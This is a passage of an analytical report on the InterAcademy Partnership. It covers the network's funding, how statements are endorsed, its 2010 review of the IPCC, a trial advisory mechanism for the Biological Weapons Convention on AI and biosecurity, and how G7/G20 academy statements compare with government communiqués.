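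The InterAcademy Partnership's *Activities* page describes these payments as seed funds that typically attract much more money from elsewhere. In 2024, academies in South Korea, Austria, Argentina and Brazil provided money and secretariat staff for the Asian, European and American networks. No such support is listed for the African network, so cuts in IAP's funding may hurt it most.

Some money also goes directly to academies. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Call for IAP Competitive Grants Proposal 2024* (2024) offered up to $200,000 in total, from the Simons grant and Italy's contribution. IAP awarded nine grants of $7,000 to $40,000 each. Recipients included the Academy of Sciences of Moldova, the Kenyan academy and the Australian Academy of Science. Trieste's accounts show $117,200 for competitive grants in 2025, up from $15,000 in 2024.

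### What the accounts leave out

The two offices' accounts understate what donors spend on work that carries IAP's name, because partner organisations hold some of the money. One example is the German national academy's grant for the food and agriculture study. In 2016 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton also held grants from the Carnegie Corporation. The Smithsonian Science Education Center still raises and manages the funds for IAP's school curricula.

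Academies also give a great deal in kind. When Egypt's Academy of Scientific Research and Technology hosted the 2025 conference and General Assembly in Cairo, it provided staff, organisation and logistics for 164 participants. Five other academies, from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Britain, helped to pay for travel. The accounts do not include a value for any of this. IAP estimated in 2016 that academies and regional networks had contributed more than $1 million that year, which would be more than Italy gave. But the estimate combined hosting, travel and staff time with money from other donors, and IAP did not explain how it reached the figure.

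The accounts also do not put a value on experts' time. IAP's working groups on biosecurity and urban health had 34 members in 2025, not counting observers, and the Board and committees add dozens more. If each of the 34 gave ten days a year at $500 a day, their time would be worth $170,000, about as much as the Washington office spent on all its projects.

The accounts also cannot show whether a funder influenced any advice. They show which subjects attracted money, and a foundation that works on climate change had an obvious interest in a study of cleaner transport, but it could have chosen the subject without affecting the conclusions. Checking for influence would require the grant agreements, the drafts and the reviewers' comments. The only recorded condition on Italy's money concerns the office's location, and no source suggests that Italy has tried to change a report.

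## What the published advice shows about the structure at work

IAP needs the support of most of its members to issue a statement in their name, so statements take time and show agreement better than dissent. Expert groups working under IAP's name can go into more detail and sometimes move faster, but the member academies do not vote on their conclusions. The clearest case of anyone acting on the network's advice is the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the UN climate panel, which predates the merger.

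### From proposal to statement

The InterAcademy Partnership described the procedure at IAP for Health in 2016. A member academy proposed a subject, and the executive committee decided whether to accept it. Member academies then nominated experts, and a working group drawn from the nominees wrote the text. IAP for Health released the text only if more than half of its members endorsed it.

The UK Academy of Medical Sciences led the work on that year's statement, "A Call for Action to Improve the Reproducibility of Biomedical Research". Research is reproducible if other scientists who repeat it get the same result. The statement made recommendations to universities, funders, journals, individual researchers and academies. It needed endorsements from 40 of the network's 78 members and received more than 45. IAP for Health released it in Beijing on 27 September 2016. IAP did not explain whether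 the roughly 30 academies that did not endorse it disagreed, had no view or never replied.

The same rule now applies to IAP as a whole. IAP publishes a statement only after a majority of its members have endorsed it, according to its *Statements* page, which means 77 of 153 academies. An academy that stays silent therefore counts against the statement. By contrast, 62 votes can be enough to amend the statutes. One statement from 2021 had 75 signatories, according to *Inter Academy Medical Panel*, an online encyclopedia entry. If that figure is right, the statement only just passed, since IAP had more than 140 members at the time.

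Under the InterAcademy Partnership's 2021 statutes, a standing Statements Committee oversees the choice of subjects, the drafting, the endorsements and the publication. Member academies nominate its members and the Board confirms them.

A recent example suggests how long the process can take. After holding a webinar on science education and trust in science in March 2025, IAP decided to prepare a statement on the subject. Academia Europaea's *Call for Expert Nominations* (2025) gave academies until 4 July to propose members of the working group. The highlights of 2025 that the InterAcademy Partnership (2026) published the following February did not include a finished statement. The idea for this statement came from IAP itself, not from a member academy as in 2016.

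IAP can support another organisation's work much more easily. Under its *Criteria for IAP endorsement or agreement to collaborate*, the decision rests with the secretariat and a majority of the co-chairs, which means at least four, and the academies have no vote. However, IAP should generally refuse last-minute requests to endorse a finished text that it had no chance to revise.

### Expert panels and the climate review

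For a longer report, academies nominate experts and leave the conclusions to them. The InterAcademy Council's rules, printed in the National Research Council's *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002), required it to ask all the academies in the InterAcademy Panel for names. The agency that requested a study could also suggest panellists, but the Council made the final choice, and two-thirds of its board had to approve the list. IAP still asks all its members for nominations. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that accusations of bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

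These safeguards mattered in 2010, when the Council reviewed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC's 2007 report had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and critics were questioning the rest of its work. In March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the Council to examine the IPCC's procedures, but not to judge the climate science.

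A committee of twelve wrote the review, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. It took less than six months. The committee found that the IPCC's assessments had been successful overall but that its management had not kept up with the size of the task. It recommended:

- an executive committee that included people from outside the IPCC
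- an executive director to run the secretariat
- a limit of one assessment cycle for the chair and other senior leaders
- a strict conflict-of-interest policy
- a stronger role for the editors who check that authors respond to reviewers' comments
- more consistent language about uncertainty.

The IPCC's member governments adopted much of this at meetings in Busan in October 2010 and Abu Dhabi in May 2011. They set up an executive committee, agreed on a conflict-of-interest policy and revised the guidance on uncertainty and on correcting errors. But they filled the committee with the IPCC's own office-holders, did not create the post of executive director, and let Pachauri stay on for another cycle. They were more willing to change how authors and reviewers worked than to let outsiders help run the organisation.

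This is better evidence of influence than most advisory bodies can offer, because readers can compare the recommendations with the decisions that followed. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The IPCC had asked for the review, was under public pressure, and had the power to carry out the recommendations. A statement addressed to the world's governments in general has none of these advantages.

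IAP's present work with the IPCC is more modest. It is an observer organisation, and in 2025 it ran two webinars on how to become an author or reviewer. It also set up a programme with the physics centre ICTP, using money from Wellcome, a British health foundation, for early-career researchers from poorer countries to assist the lead authors of the next assessment. IAP counted 2,600 eligible applications for what became 57 places. The programme may somewhat widen the range of people who work on the assessment, but it does not give IAP a say in the conclusions.

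### One set of questions for four regions

For the food and agriculture project, which the German national academy led from 2015, each of the four regional networks set up a working group, and all four groups answered the same ten questions for their own region. The groups were due to publish regional reports in late 2017, followed by a global synthesis comparing those reports. The Australian Academy of Science dates the synthesis to November 2018.

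The InterAcademy Partnership wanted the project to produce strong common messages, but also to explain the scientific basis for differences in policy between regions. That is hard to do in a short statement that 77 academies have to accept. Separate reports also gave African and Latin American academies control over the account of their own regions, which they would not have had as a minority on a single panel. But this approach took more than three years and depended on a large German grant.

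IAP saw the project as a model for later ones and used a similar "regional-to-global" approach for climate change and health. Its 2024 report on cleaner transport in Africa, written with the African network, also followed a European report on the same subject.

### A trial run for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975, has no scientific advisory body. Its member states have discussed creating one for several years. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), no state objects in principle, but they have not agreed on how it should work. One proposal is a "hybrid" that combines an open-ended body, in which many experts can take part, with a smaller expert group. IAP and the US National Academies tested this model on the topic of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects biosecurity.

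The open-ended stage took place online on 14 November 2023, in two sessions to suit different time zones. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) counted more than 75 experts from 40 countries. A smaller group of 38 experts from 32 countries then met in Trieste. IAP's summary dates that meeting to March 2024, but its meeting report, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), dates it to 27 and 28 February. The experts came from all five UN regional groups.

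The experts discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and international cooperation. Their main general conclusion was that the treaty's members need to review trends in AI continuously, especially where it affects biology, rather than assess them once. This is sensible because the technology changes quickly, and the same reasoning applies to the experts' own report, which describes AI as it stood in early 2024.

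IAP and the US academies concluded that the hybrid model was "feasible and valuable". However, they were judging their own exercise, which could show only that such a group can meet and produce a useful report, not whether governments would agree on its members, budget or subjects. IAP presented the results in Geneva in December 2024, to 26 people in person and more than 50 online. The treaty still had no advisory body then, and UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, was still holding discussions on how one might be composed.

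Speakers at the UNIDIR event drew lessons from the scientific board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose 25 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They also argued that a report that records dissent can be more useful than one that hides it. IAP's statements do not record dissent. An academy that disagrees can withhold its endorsement, but readers do not learn why.

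### IAP's other work on AI

IAP does not appear to have issued a statement on AI on behalf of its members. Most of its work on the subject has been through meetings. In September 2024 it held a webinar on national academies' views of AI. At the Cairo conference in December 2025, one session covered responsible AI in education, research, farming and health care, and a side event covered AI and science diplomacy. IAP also appointed a new biosecurity working group in 2025, whose remit includes emerging technologies.

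The most specific work concerned wildfires. In March 2025, 26 experts from ten countries met in Madrid to compare ways of predicting how fires spread and which communities are at risk. McGrath and colleagues report that physics-based models were accurate but needed a lot of computing power and expertise. Statistical and AI-driven models were easier to use on a large scale, but they relied on past data and might do worse as the climate changed. The experts recommended using the different kinds together. The workshop's chair, the engineer Hussam Mahmoud, wrote the report, and IAP published it.

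Other groups of academies have taken positions on AI more readily. In a joint statement on AI for sustainable development, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) objected to the concentration of AI capability in a few countries and firms. The forum brings together academies from Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and other BRICS countries. Many of IAP's members in poorer countries would probably agree with the objection, but some in rich countries might not, and a text that satisfied 77 IAP members could have less substance.

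The United Nations chose a different structure for advice on AI. The General Assembly created an expert panel by resolution on 26 August 2025, and the panel's members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page. The panel scheduled the launch of its preliminary report for 1 July 2026, ten months after the resolution. It has a mandate from governments and covers only AI, while IAP has to fit AI in among its other work. But IAP's academies can choose their own questions without asking governments to agree on a mandate.

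### The G7 and G20 academies

The academies of the G7 and G20 countries issue joint statements before the yearly summits. These are not IAP statements, although many of the same academies are involved. The leaders of the participating academies sign them, and an academy from the host country normally leads. The National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues* page describes the texts as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". An academy can decline to sign, but this is exceptional, according to the Royal Society's *G-Science Academies meetings* page.

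IAP statements and G20 academies' statements are easy to confuse. The Australian Academy of Science lists a G20 text from July 2018 as an "IAP S20 Statement" ("S20" is the name for the G20's academies), and IAP reports on G20 statements on its website. Some people are also involved in both groups. Cherry Murray, IAP's treasurer, is also the international secretary of the US National Academy of Sciences, which led the G20 academies' work in 2026.

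That year's G20 statement, on technology for dealing with natural disasters, came out on 10 November, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Science Academies from G20 Nations Identify Opportunities for Their Governments* (2026). The academies planned to present it before the December summit in Miami. Gibson's *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience* (2026) reports that the academies called for better data on hazards and vulnerable populations, common technical standards, and warning systems that keep working when power or internet connections fail. They also wanted AI and other advanced technologies to support human expertise rather than replace it, with human oversight, local checks and continuous evaluation.

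The process is faster because about twenty academies have to agree instead of 77, and the summit gives them a deadline. In May 2026 the G7 academies produced three statements at once, on the Arctic, large satellite constellations and brain health (Royal Society, *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges*, 2026). But most of IAP's members take no part, including nearly all those in the poorest countries. Murray thanked academy members around the world for their comments on the disaster statement, and US experts for helping to draft and review it.

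The academies' statements also depend on the governments' summits. In 2014 they issued none because the other G8 countries had suspended Russia, which was due to host the summit. In the 2026 text they left decisions on data governance, security and privacy to national authorities. This doesn't show that any government interfered, and academies may well think such decisions belong to elected politicians. But academies that write for their own governments have some reason to avoid embarrassing them.

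### Do governments follow the advice?

IAP paid for a study of this question, which Ben Bleasdale of the consultancy CultureBase carried out. For the InterAcademy Partnership's *A comparative analysis of themes across S- and G-Statements* (2024), Bleasdale collected 46 publications by the G7, G8 and G20 academies and 76 by the governments, all from 2013 to 2023. He identified 42 themes by reading the documents and recorded whether each theme was a major subject, a minor one or absent in each year. He then looked at who had raised it first and found four patterns:

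| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Academies and governments raised the theme together | Climate change, international scientific collaboration |
| Academies raised it first | Neglected tropical diseases, public involvement in science |
| Academies raised it but governments mostly did not follow | Neuroscience, the assessment of researchers |
| Governments raised it first or gave it more attention | AI, poverty and economic growth, intellectual property |

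The G7 leaders issued a "common vision" on AI in 2018, a year before the academies' statement on AI and society. Bleasdale suggests that academies could take up new subjects sooner if they openly admitted that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. He also thinks they may have written little about poverty and growth because not all of them have expertise in the social sciences.

Bleasdale acknowledges that the study cannot show that academies influenced governments. He used only published documents and interviewed nobody. An academy and a government might both have written about Covid-19 in response to the pandemic. Academies and governments also talk to each other while preparing their texts, so a host government could have suggested a subject that the academies then appeared to raise first.

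The method probably makes the agreement look closer than it was. The 42 themes all came from the academies' statements, so a subject that only governments discussed could not count as a mismatch. Bleasdale mentions security, for example, which was common in the governments' documents and rare in the academies'. He also combined the G7 and G20 for each year, so a statement to one group could match a communiqué from the other. When both sides mention climate change almost every year, the timing of those mentions shows very little.

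In the preface, IAP's leaders, Margaret Hamburg and Stephanie Burton, nevertheless call it "clear" that academies and governments are well aligned. They say governments may have discussed the ignored themes behind the scenes. That is plausible, but if agreement counts as a sign of success and silence does not count as failure, the comparison cannot produce a result unfavorable to the academies. Interviews with the officials who drafted the communiqués would be a better test.

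People outside the academies have published little criticism of IAP's advice, perhaps because few of them follow it closely. In its own reports, IAP mostly measures its activity: webinars, website visits and presentations to policymakers. For the African transport report, it lists several presentations, including one to an African Union panel on emerging technologies, but no decision that changed as a result. The European network has a more concrete example of politicians using its advice. Fifty members of the European Parliament cited its statement on deep-sea mining in a letter to the Norwegian government.
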